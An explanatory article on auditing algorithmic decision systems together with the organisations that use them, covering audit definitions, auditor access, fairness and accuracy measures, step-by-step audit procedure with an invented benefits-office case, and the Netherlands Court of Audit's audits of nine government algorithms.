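# Auditing algorithms in use together with the organisations that run them

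## What it means to audit an algorithm and the organisation using it

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide whom to interview for a job, which benefit claims to investigate and which prisoners are likely to reoffend. People usually call such software an "algorithm", whether it follows a few hand-written rules or uses a model fitted to thousands of past cases. Usually, an outside company or group (the vendor) builds and supplies the software, and the organisation that uses it in its work (the operator) sets it up. The operator's staff then read the output and decide what to do with it.

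An audit is an independent assessment of a defined system or practice against stated criteria, meant to hold someone to account. Some audits, called model-only audits, examine only the software's inputs, outputs and error or selection rates. Others also examine the organisational context: the people, procedures, training, incentives, contracts and oversight that determine how an algorithm's output is produced and what happens to it afterwards.

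### Audits, tests, impact assessments and certificates

Suppose a hospital's engineers run a diagnostic tool on 1,000 old scans and it reads 920 correctly. That is a test with a result of 92%. For an audit, someone separate from the engineers must compare that result with a written requirement, say 95% (the audit criterion), and state, with the evidence, that the tool falls short (the finding). An audit also requires the hospital to answer for the shortfall.

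*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) builds its definition from the same parts: an independent assessor, a named target, articulated expectations and the aim of accountability. It excludes academic studies of fairness in the abstract because no specific party has to respond to them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which includes systematic adherence to an established standard and which most published "audits" of AI systems would not meet. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out that the international standards body ISO speaks of auditing processes but evaluating products. A bias check of a hiring tool is therefore not an audit in ISO's terms.

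An impact assessment usually comes before an audit. Before switching a system on, an organisation asks itself what could go wrong and what it will do about it. The EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. Canada's federal government has used a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Such an exercise is a self-assessment, because the organisation mostly answers the questions about itself. It can still be useful to an auditor. *Independent Evaluations* (NTIA, 2024), a US government publication, describes self-assessments as a frequent starting point for independent ones.

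In certification, an outside body attests that something meets a set of requirements. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the audit as the step that supplies the evidence. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) stresses that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's governance processes and documents. It does not certify the behaviour of any system, so a certified company could still run a bad algorithm.

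### Who does the auditing, and what they can see

An audit is internal when the organisation carries it out itself, through people who did not build the system. It is commissioned when the organisation hires an outsider, and external when an outsider such as a regulator, researcher or journalist acts without being commissioned by the organisation. Other writers classify audits differently. Birhane and colleagues count every auditor with a contract as internal, while Cen and Alur call the hired outsider "external" and the unhired one "third-party". The disagreement is partly about money. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that a consultant paid by the audited company may not count as external oversight, whatever the label.

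Auditors' access to a system matters as much as who pays them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access. With black-box access, auditors can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect its internals, such as a model's learned weights. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of in-house tests. Even with all of this access, auditors learn little about how caseworkers use the system's scores, so they also need interviews, observation and records of actual decisions.

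Internal auditors can in principle get all of this, unless a vendor keeps its software closed even to the operator. But they report to the people they are judging. Commissioned auditors see only what the contract allows, and the client may control what happens to the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited a Latin American government's model that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Eticas had broad access to the data and delivered its report in March 2020. The commissioning institutions never released the report, and the findings came out only six years later, with the country's name removed.

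External auditors are the most varied group. Regulators often have legal powers to demand documents and run compliance checks, while a researcher or campaign group may be able to examine only the public side of a system. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records across databases, but could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead. Some writers would not call that kind of work an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, makes formal access a condition.

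### One score in two offices

An invented case shows the effect of organisational context. Two benefits offices, East and West, use the same software, which scores each claim from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of an error and suggests an investigation at 7 or above. One woman's claim scores 8, mainly because she moved house three times in a year. Her file contains a letter explaining that her landlord moved her each time for repairs.

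In East, the score appears at the top of the file. An officer who decides not to investigate a claim scoring above 7 must write a justification and get a supervisor to sign it. With thirty files to clear, the officer opens an investigation. In West, the officer reads the file first, finds the letter, records "no investigation" and only then sees the score of 8. She looks at the file again, decides that the letter explains the score and keeps her decision.

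Suppose that in each office the software flags 40 of 1,000 honest claimants. If East's officers overturn 4 of those flags and West's overturn 24, 36 honest people face an investigation in East and 16 in West. The software's false alarm rate is 4% in both offices, so an audit of the model alone would find no difference between them.

Two mechanisms could produce the gap. One is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models the other, in which a decision-maker expects a mistake to hurt more when it went against the recommendation. Such a person follows the recommendation too often even while doubting it, and East's paperwork makes going against it even less appealing.

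Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, directly tested whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing advice. They asked 150 members of the public in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI system that was wrong in one case out of three. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the advice were right, against 36.8% of those who had already seen it. When the advice was correct, those who had already seen it did better, so showing the score late also has a drawback. Once the early judges had seen the wrong advice and could revise their answers, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, against 34.2% for the other group at the same step, a difference too small to rule out chance. If benefits officers behave similarly, West's procedure protects claimants only to the extent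 that officers stick to what they first wrote.

These were laypeople judging prepared cases. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts also shifted their assessments towards an AI system's output, apparently more under time pressure.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on courts' use of risk scores for defendants and found frequent overrides and little sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who worked without it. In Virginia, the median judge granted alternatives to prison to only about 40% of the offenders a tool recommended for them, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. By contrast, Agudo and colleagues cite a figure showing that officials in Catalonia's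 prisons disagreed with a reoffending score 3.2% of the time. The tools and jobs differ, so these rates are not strictly comparable, but they vary so widely that it is unsafe to guess how staff will treat a score.

Staff can also compensate for a faulty system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where some of the scores shown to call workers were miscalculated. The workers drew on other information and were more likely to override the scores that were badly wrong. An audit of the model alone would have found the miscalculation but not that staff were often correcting for it.

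### Three measures

The impact ratio compares the rates at which groups are selected. If an employer shortlists 30 of 200 women (15%) and 40 of 200 men (20%), the ratio is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The denominator is usually the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US employment practice, based on federal guidelines from 1978. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, treats this threshold as a benchmark rather than a legal verdict, and reports the ratio alongside a test of statistical significance. The test matters because, with 200 people in each group, a gap this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if the employer treated both groups alike, whereas with 2,000 in each group, chance would be a very poor explanation.

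The area under the curve measures how well scores rank people. It is the share of all possible pairs of one person who later reoffended and one who did not in which the reoffender had the higher score. If two people reoffended, with scores of 8 and 5, and three did not, with scores of 6, 3 and 2, there are six possible pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in every pair except the one with scores of 5 and 6, so the result is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

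A high area under the curve can mislead, because it summarises how well a model ranks cases across every possible cut-off, while an office uses only one. The child-welfare model that Eticas audited had an area under the curve of 0.94. At the cut-off in use, it flagged the top 5% of children, including 73% of those whom the authorities later separated from their families. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated. At these rates, the model would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 children, including roughly 220 of the 300 who were later separated, and would miss the other 80.

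A tool is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual ones. If it gives 100 people a 30% risk of reoffending, about 30 of them should reoffend. If 15 do, the tool overstates the risk by a factor of two. A poorly calibrated tool can still be excellent at ranking people, since doubling every score leaves their order unchanged. Poor calibration can also be deliberate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a Brazilian hospital tool that predicted death for 31.2% of men when 17.4% died. The tool is designed to overpredict so that it misses fewer patients in danger, but this causes more false alarms. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on what nurses do when an alarm is raised.

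### How far an audit should reach

An audit's result can depend on which stage of a process the auditor measures. Suppose hiring software recommends 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men, giving an impact ratio of 1.0. If recruiters then shortlist 60 of those women and 80 of those men, the ratio for the whole process drops to 0.75. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system or organisation from one part of it.

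Bias can also enter before the audited tool is used. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021) point out in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* that a corrected CV-ranking tool can only rank the people who applied, and a biased advertising tool may already have narrowed that group. They add that software claiming to read trustworthiness from facial expressions might treat every group equally and still rest on bad science, which selection rates cannot reveal. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) warns that changing the interface, the screening rules or the permissions can alter the behaviour on which an earlier approval was based. A narrow audit that finds no problems can also do harm because, as *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) notes, a poorly designed audit can lend credibility to a system that does not work.

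The main objection to a wider scope is that it makes results harder to compare and repeat. Cen and Alur defend black-box testing because an auditor can cheaply run one standard test on many systems, repeat it after an update, and attribute the result to the system with little room for dispute. They are arguing against demands for access to developers' code and training data, but their argument applies at least as strongly to interviews and workplace observation. Model-only audits of fifty hiring tools can produce comparable numbers, while studies of fifty personnel departments produce separate accounts that might have been different if another auditor had interviewed different recruiters. A wider scope also makes causes harder to identify, because a gap in final outcomes could come from the software, the staff or the mix of applicants.

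This objection is serious, but it bears more on how to run wide audits than on whether to run them. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show whether developers follow good practice. On the other side, Marsh, in *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, rejects overly simple standard frameworks, but Brundage and colleagues want a standardised process with reproducible procedures wherever feasible. *Auditing of AI* (2024) recommends combining narrow technical assessment with broad assessment of the organisation. Auditors can also count parts of the context. One auditor could record how often East's and West's officers depart from the score, in which direction, and how often they turn out to be right, and a second auditor with the same records could check the count.

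## How a structured audit is carried out, step by step

Studies of fifty personnel departments are easier to compare if the people doing them follow a written procedure. Several exist besides the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework for government algorithms and the professional procedures for auditing large online platforms. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before a product's launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering documents), testing and reflection. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2024) sets out an "end-to-end, socio-technical" audit of systems as organisations use them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published the checklist without adopting it as an official position.

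*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Khoa Lam, Benjamin Lange and colleagues, proposes the criterion audit, which is modelled on financial auditing. The organisation submits evidence, and an outside auditor judges it against a published list of requirements. Lam, Lange and their co-authors all work for a firm that sells such audits.

Other procedures cover one part of an audit in more depth. Sloane and colleagues offer a matrix for testing the assumptions behind hiring tools. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, experiment on a system's users. Harvey, Moss and colleagues (August 2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, propose that auditors learn the operators' job before testing anything.

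| Procedure | Who audits | Main evidence | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-stage internal audit (Raji and colleagues) | The company's own staff, before launch | Design documents, interviews with engineers, tests | A file of documents from every stage |
| End-to-end socio-technical audit (Galdon Clavell) | An auditor working with the development team | Documents, a map of the decision, bias tests | Internal, public and follow-up reports |
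| Criterion audit (*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*) | An independent outsider | Evidence that the organisation submits and the auditor verifies | A public verdict on each criterion and a certificate |
| Matrix for hiring tools (Sloane and colleagues) | Anyone, inside or outside | Sales material, interviews, historical research | A list of assumptions to test |
| User-side experiments (Lam and colleagues) | Outside researchers | Users' reactions when the output changes | Measured effects on users |
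| Contextual audit (Harvey and colleagues) | Outside researchers | Training with operators and watching them | Tests that follow real working practice |

A third invented benefits office, North, illustrates the steps. It has forty officers and uses the same software as East and West to flag claims that score 7 or above.

### Setting the scope and criteria

The auditor first writes down which system, version, office and period the audit covers, and what North must do to pass. Harvey and colleagues insist on choosing one specific use of a system, because no auditor can evaluate everything it might produce. The use also determines the risk, since the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, as Raji and colleagues point out.

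Criteria need to be precise enough that evidence can show whether they are met. "Oversight must be adequate" is too vague because it doesn't define adequate oversight. The criterion audit requires that a person or committee is accountable for the risk of bias, has influence over changes to the product, and was already doing the job before the audit began. Because of the last condition, an organisation can't meet the criterion by appointing a committee just before the audit. For North, the auditor writes two criteria: officers must read a claimant's documents before they decide whether to investigate, and the office must record every departure from the score and the reason for it.

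A client can determine an audit's result in advance by narrowing its scope. If North's managers let the auditor examine only the software, the auditor cannot test either criterion. Clients can also look for a lenient auditor, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass.

Galdon Clavell concedes that auditing an existing system does not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist, although her checklist includes a question about whether the organisation considered alternatives. The internal audit described by Raji and colleagues has an advantage here because it takes place before launch and can lead the company to abandon the product.

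### Mapping the decision

Next, the auditor maps a claim's path from arrival to final decision. Galdon Clavell separates the model (the trained scoring rules), the system (the model with its data feeds and screens) and the process (everything that happens to a claim, including what officers do with the score). The auditor can draft this map from the first documents, and the development team then completes and validates it. Developers may not know how an office uses their software, so it would be wise to have North's officers correct the map too.

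The auditor then identifies where things could go wrong. Galdon Clavell lists eight points at which bias can enter, from how data represent the world to how decisions change it. Raji and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering, failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists the foreseeable failures and ranks them for testing. In an imagined child-abuse screening tool, for example, a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

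The map of the system should also include small features of the interface. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes hiring software that splits its results into pages, which makes recruiters much more likely to contact candidates on the first page. An auditor who did not know this might count everyone on the list as selected and calculate a misleading impact ratio.

To examine why anyone expects the tool to work, an auditor can use the matrix of Sloane and colleagues. It has seven entries: the tool's name, the hiring stage at which it operates, its goal, its data, its function, its assumptions and the intellectual history of those assumptions. For a tool that scores applicants on computer games, they recorded the assumption that gameplay predicts success at work. They traced it to the idea that ability is innate and can be revealed by tests, which they link to eugenics.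 They filled in these examples from public material and historical research, so an auditor should treat the entries as questions for the developers and the hiring managers. The matrix covers one tool at a time, unlike Galdon Clavell's map, which follows the whole decision.

### Collecting documents

North's auditor asks for the user manual, training slides, the contract with the vendor, any impact assessment, records of past errors and six months of logs. Galdon Clavell has the auditor mark each expected document as available, unavailable or not applicable, and the organisation must justify any that are unavailable. She also has the auditor ask how the organisation manages and uses the software, including whether the contracts divide up responsibility for maintenance, whether anyone has defined what a given score means, and what the organisation requires of the people who interpret it.

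Raji and colleagues warn that documents are often scattered across teams or missing, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists inconsistent documentation among the main obstacles to auditing. Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors make the product team write what is missing, or write it themselves. These documents fill gaps in the file but are weaker evidence, because a justification written during the audit shows how the team explains its choice now, which may not be why it made the choice two years ago. Auditors should therefore put the true date on every such document, and should not treat documents they wrote themselves as independent confirmation.

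The criterion audit depends most heavily on this step, in which the organisation runs its own tests and the outside auditor checks their quality. This method is called indirect verification. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* defends it partly on grounds of independence, since auditors who run the tests themselves may struggle to judge them impartially. But it concedes that testing the system directly may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Indirect verification also gives an advantage to organisations that keep good records, regardless of how their officers work in practice.

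### Interviewing

The published procedures differ on whom auditors interview. Raji and colleagues interview those close to development. Sloane and colleagues add the hiring managers who buy and operate the tool, and Galdon Clavell sometimes includes the people a system affects. An auditor at North would want to talk to officers, supervisors, whoever trains new staff, whoever maintains the software, the vendor's developers, and claimants or their advisers. Staff who handle appeals are easy to forget, but they see mistakes the officers may never hear about.

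Talking to both developers and officers matters because, as Raji and colleagues note, decisions that make sense locally can fail in combination. North's vendor might set a low threshold because it expects officers to weed out false alarms. The officers might trust the flags because they assume the vendor set a strict threshold. Each side's account would sound sensible on its own, so an auditor who heard only one could miss the problem.

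Raji and colleagues ask for "a range of individuals", which leaves the number open. Suppose that one officer in five in a large workforce uses a certain workaround. If the auditor interviews five officers at random, there is a 33% chance that none of them uses it. With ten interviews the chance falls to 11%, and with fourteen it is below 5%. This assumes that officers who use the workaround will admit it. Many interviewers continue until they stop learning anything new, which is reasonable as long as they have covered every role, shift and level of experience. Even fourteen interviews are too few to estimate how common a practice is, so the auditor needs records for that.

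How the auditor chooses interviewees matters at least as much as how many there are. A manager who draws up the list may pick the most articulate or most loyal officers without intending to mislead anyone, so it is safer for the auditor to draw names from the full staff list.

People also tend to give the answer that seems safe, which depends on the office. If North's policy is that officers always make the final decision, an officer with her manager in the room will probably say that she often overrules the score. If the office blames officers when a claim they cleared turns out to be fraudulent, she may not mention the times she overruled it. The auditor therefore can't assume that staff will always exaggerate their independence or always understate it. It helps to interview officers alone and managers separately, and to explain beforehand who will read the notes. Promising anonymity in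 a team of three would be dishonest, because colleagues could work out who said what.

The wording of questions can reduce the problem. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists because they encourage box-ticking, and the advice suits interviews too. An officer asked "Do you use your own judgement?" is likely to say yes. It is better to ask her to open the last flagged claim that she decided not to investigate and explain what she did. If she cannot find one, she may rarely overrule the system's flags.

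Honest people also misremember. When Lam and colleagues asked people which online adverts they had seen in their browsers, they recognised about 41% of those they had seen and wrongly claimed to recognise about 21% of those they had not. Officers surely remember their own decisions better than adverts, but a few memorable disagreements could still make overruling seem more common than it is.

An auditor therefore checks each important statement against something the speaker did not produce for the audit. The criterion audit suggests examining official communication logs or watching the organisation repeat a calculation. At North, the auditor can use attendance records to check a supervisor's claim that everyone received training, and can check the code to see whether officers can actually change a score. These sources also have limits. A manual describes what should happen, code determines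 what the software allows, and a log contains only what someone programmed it to record.

### Watching people work

The contextual audit gives the most detailed published account of observation. Harvey and colleagues studied motion capture at New York University, where cameras track markers on a person's body and software infers the skeleton's position. They spent a day learning to calibrate the cameras and place the markers, then two weeks running their own experiments, during which they asked the regular practitioners for help and interviewed them informally. They asked to see what the practitioners did, including where it differed from best practice.

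The audit team found that the practitioners largely took the system's accuracy on trust. They accepted the measurements when the figure on the screen "look[ed] right" and recalibrated when limbs came out twisted or necks too long. Nobody checked the results with another instrument. An error too small to look odd would have gone unnoticed, so the team decided to test for such errors by also measuring people with a tape.

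People may follow the rules more carefully when an auditor sits beside them, but the auditor can compare the logs from those days with logs from ordinary weeks. Auditors who do the job themselves make beginners' mistakes. Harvey and colleagues expected to place markers less accurately than the professionals, and concluded that their audit had covered both the system and themselves as its operators.

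At North, the auditor sits with officers for two days and writes down every difference between the manual and what they do. One officer notices that a claimant's address history is wrong and corrects it. The score drops from 8 to 5, and the suggestion to investigate disappears.

### Testing the software

Galdon Clavell's minimum for testing requires the auditor to identify the groups at risk of unfair treatment, compare the system's output with a benchmark, examine the training data, and calculate the difference and the ratio between the groups' rates.

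Testing outputs alone can miss a problem that began earlier. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (2024), imagine a company with a reputation for not hiring women. Only very strong female candidates apply, and the company, worried about its image, accepts women and men at equal rates. Women will need to meet a higher standard than men to be selected by a model trained on these records, yet the model's impact ratio will be close to 1. The auditor can detect a warning sign by comparing the training data with the wider population, which would show how few women applied. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore compare the training data, the records from daily use, and population statistics.

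They tried this on 1994 US census data, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Standard tools showed that the model favoured men. The wider comparison also showed that men and white people were over-represented in the training data, and that the gap between men and women was larger in the training records (19 percentage points) than in the model's predictions (16). A developer who adjusted only the model would have left the faulty records in place. Part of the demonstration is weak because it compares 1994 data with a 2020 census, so some of the ethnic difference could reflect population change.

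Sloane and colleagues propose a different kind of test, based on the assumptions behind a tool. If a vendor claims that its tool measures a stable personality, the tool should give the same result when the same person's CV is submitted in two file formats. An outsider can check this without seeing the code.

Lam and colleagues also tested how people respond to targeted adverts. They recorded the online adverts that 244 paid volunteers saw for a week, then paired the volunteers at random and swapped their adverts for another week. People responded better to adverts aimed at them than to their partner's, but they grew to like the partner's adverts more within the week, so familiarity may explain part of targeting's success. The experiment covered only desktop browsers, so volunteers still saw their own adverts on their phones.

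Auditors cannot apply this method to North unchanged, because swapping scores could send honest claimants into an investigation. Lam and colleagues similarly argue that it would be unethical to have judges make real rulings with a range of algorithms. Invented case files avoid the harm, but officers may take more care over a test than over the thirtieth file of the day.

Auditors sometimes see the software's output but never learn what staff finally decided. Galdon Clavell and colleagues ask whether anyone could validate a system from the output alone. The safest approach is to limit the finding to the software.

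### When staff and logs disagree

Ten of North's officers have told the auditor that they often overrule the score, and most estimate that they do so for about one flagged claim in three. According to the log, officers received 2,400 flagged claims in six months and overruled 100 of them, or about 4%. These numbers are invented, but an auditor could easily find such a conflict.

When the log and the officers disagree, Harvey and colleagues' symmetry rule is a better guide than believing the log because it is a record. The rule, which they take from the sociology of science, is to treat each of two conflicting measurements as provisionally true and work out what would follow. They used it to compare bone measurements made by tape and by camera, because neither method could establish a bone's true length. If North's log is right, the officers are misremembering or saying what the office wants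 to hear. If the officers are right, the log must be missing something.

The officer who corrected an address has already given the auditor a clue. The vendor's developer confirms that when a claim is corrected, the software replaces its old score with the new one, so the claim disappears from the list of flagged claims. The auditor finds 100 such claims in backup files. An officer then says that formally overruling a score requires a supervisor's signature. To avoid this, some officers open an investigation and close it the same day without contacting the claimant. The log records all 150 of these cases as agreement with the score.

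The auditor reads all 250 files. In 80 of the corrected claims and 120 of the same-day closures, the officer's notes show doubt about the flag. The other 50 are routine corrections and duplicates. Officers therefore overruled the score in 300 of the original 2,500 claims (100 in the log and 200 outside it), or 12%. This is three times the logged rate but far below one in three.

Much of the remaining gap comes from who was interviewed. North's manager chose the ten interviewees, including the six most experienced officers, who overruled 120 of their 375 flagged claims, or 32%. Their estimate was accurate for their own claims, but the other thirty-four officers overruled 180 of 2,125, or about 8%. The auditor would have been wrong to treat the ten interviewees as typical of all forty officers.

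North fails the criterion on recording, because 200 of the 300 departures are missing from the log. The auditor can't judge the other criterion from the override rate, because an officer who reads a file carefully and agrees with the score leaves the same entry as one who never opened it. The auditor therefore checks the file-access records and finds that North fails this criterion too, because nobody opened the claimant's documents in 880 of the 2,200 claims where officers followed the score.

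Nobody investigated those claims, so the evidence doesn't show how many contained errors or whether the officers were right to overrule.

### Reply, report and follow-up

Before publishing, the auditor sends North a draft. The criterion audit limits the organisation's review to factual errors and omissions that matter to the result. Without this limit, a right of reply can turn into a negotiation over the result. North's manager shows that 80 of the 880 claims arrived by post and that officers read those documents on paper. The auditor checks this and reduces the number of claims to 800. The manager also wants "not met" changed to "partly met", because the office was short of staff. That is a request for a different judgement, so the auditor keeps the finding and prints the explanation beside it.

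*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires the published report to give the verdict on each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The report can also state what was out of scope and whether the auditor offers limited or reasonable assurance. The system then receives a certificate showing whether it passed. Financial auditors have four standard types of opinion with defined meanings, but AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent, so readers may not know how far to rely on a pass.

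Galdon Clavell divides the reporting differently. An internal report, which the organisation may keep private, describes the problems and possible remedies. A public report describes the system, the method, the changes made and any further recommendations, and sets a timetable and measures for later audits. Periodic reports then show whether the organisation has kept testing and fixing the system.

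She also expects auditors to propose solutions and monitor them, which she notes financial auditors do not do. This makes an audit more useful to an organisation that wants to improve, but the auditor may then return a year later to judge their own advice. A different auditor would be a sensible choice for that visit.

Suppose North responds by adding a button that lets officers disagree with a score without a supervisor's signature. Six months later, the override rate in the log has risen from 4% to 12%, and the manager announces that staff now challenge the software three times as often. The officers may be disagreeing no more often than before, since the auditor had already found a rate of 12% by reading the files. A follow-up auditor should repeat the count from the files and check how often officers still follow the score without opening the claimant's documents.

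## Audits of Dutch government algorithms and what followed

North is invented, but the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has examined real government offices in a similar way. The Court is the national audit office, which checks how ministries spend public money and carry out policy, and reports to parliament. Ministries now use algorithms for much of their work. One system applies the rules for housing, healthcare, childcare and other family benefits, and the government uses it to pay €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households, according to ministers' answers to questions from the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022).

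The Court of Audit published its first study of algorithms in January 2021, at a time of public distrust. A district court in The Hague had ruled that SyRI, a government tool for detecting fraud, breached European law. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the data protection authority had found its use of applicants' nationality discriminatory. *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2021) reported that, despite this attention, there was still no concrete tool for testing an algorithm, so the Court of Audit wrote one.

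### The framework

Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and their colleagues at the Court write in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that they first had to agree on vocabulary, because lawyers and data scientists meant different things by "bias" and even by "algorithm". They could borrow from privacy law and existing IT standards, but found the questions about models and data hardest to write. They then tried the framework on three algorithms in use, ranging from a decision tree to facial recognition.

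The framework has five perspectives, and most of its questions come with the risk that prompted them. The wording below is a shortened translation.

| Perspective | Sample question | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the organisation recorded its agreements with outside parties? | Outside experts leave and take their knowledge with them |
| Model and data | What checks compare the input with the output? | The algorithm does not work as designed |
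| Privacy | Does the organisation collect only the data it needs? | It gathers more personal data than the purpose justifies |
| IT general controls | Does the organisation change access rights as soon as someone leaves or changes jobs? | Unauthorised people reach the algorithm |
| Ethics | Did users and other stakeholders take part in development? | One-sided input makes mistakes more likely |

The Court covered ethics by attaching four principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability) to questions elsewhere in the framework, rather than writing a separate list of ethics questions. For example, the question in the last row is under model and data and is labelled "fairness".

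In an audit, the operator explains how it limits each risk and supplies documents to prove it. At least two auditors rate each measure as effective, partly effective or not effective. The operator can then comment and send more evidence, after which the auditors rate the measures again. If a measure is not effective, the auditors rate the remaining risk as high unless the context or another safeguard justifies a lower rating. An algorithm fails if the remaining risk is high on any of the main elements.

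Like the indirect verification in the criterion audit, this procedure favours organisations that keep good records. The framework covers much of the organisational context, including ownership, expertise, contracts and maintenance. But none of its questions on governance, models, data or privacy is about how often staff depart from the output, or why. East and West, the invented benefits offices that treated the same score differently, could therefore receive the same ratings.

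### Nine algorithms, three passes

In May 2022 the Court published *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms Tested"; Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), its first full audit with the framework. It chose nine algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed especially likely to go wrong. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex technology. Because the Court deliberately chose risky algorithms, the failure rate of six in nine does not apply to government as a whole. Members of parliament later asked what share of all government algorithms would fail, and the Court replied that it could not give an estimate, partly because no complete list existed (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2023).

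| Operator | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Met the requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Finds the right address for traffic fines | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals about welfare claims | Met the requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
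| Benefits department | Assesses claims for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several counts |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed on several counts |

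All three algorithms that passed are technically simple, but so are four of the six that failed. The most common problem, found at all six failing organisations, was not knowing whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to the staff who needed it. Someone without authority might have been able to change the rules for awarding a pension, although the Court did not report that anyone had.

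The migration directorate and the identity office had also outsourced their algorithms without recording clear agreements. The identity office did not know which features of a photo the vendor's software used, so it could not check whether the software rejected some groups' photos more often. In its defence, the office pointed out that an official can always overrule the software and that nobody had complained. Better evidence was available to the office in connected systems, which keep each photo for sixteen years, along with the official's reason if it was accepted against the software's advice. An auditor could search these records for a pattern in the mistakes.

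The Court studied the COVID-19 support scheme in more depth, interviewing staff at the agency and the ministry. The algorithm automatically approved low-risk applications, which were paid within five days, but it could not reject any. Officials reviewed the high-risk applications, with notes from the algorithm on what looked incomplete or contradictory. The Court did not report how often officials approved an application that the algorithm had flagged. It found that the agency had never analysed the differences between what businesses asked for and what they received, so nobody could tell whether the decisions were right.

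### A traffic fine and a crime forecast

When a camera catches a speeding car, the judicial collection agency sends the number plate to the national vehicle register. The register returns the keeper's name and address, and the agency's production system posts the fine. The agency therefore depends on another organisation's data, and a mistake could send a fine to the wrong person.

The Court found that the agency had a written agreement with the register on the quality of its service, and that it regularly monitored availability, performance and faults. Its access controls, change procedures and backups were also in order, so the algorithm passed. The auditors relied on documents and conversations, and did not sample fines to count how many had gone to the wrong address. Skipping the sample is reasonable for a simple look-up, where a wrongly fined driver will probably object.

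A pass is less informative for the Benefits Intelligence Agency, which compares records and sends municipalities a signal when, for example, someone appears to receive welfare in two places. The Court audited the agency, but the staff who use its signals work for the municipalities. Five months after the audit, ministers told parliament that they had no figures on how often municipalities acted on the signals, whether the signals were correct or what came of them.

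The police's Crime Anticipation System makes forecasts for areas instead of individuals. It uses a location's features and crime history to predict burglary, street robbery, drug dealing and other offences. Local teams can discuss the forecasts and decide what to do that week. They may send a patrol or talk to a housing association about old locks.

The Court was most concerned about the data on past crime. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug deals a month, but the police patrol one three times as often and record 30 deals there and 10 in the other. A system that learns from these records will forecast three times as much dealing in the first district. If the police patrol accordingly, next month's records will appear to confirm the forecast. The police had not checked for such an effect. They also had not done a privacy impact assessment, and they had collected nationality data that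 they did not use in the calculations.

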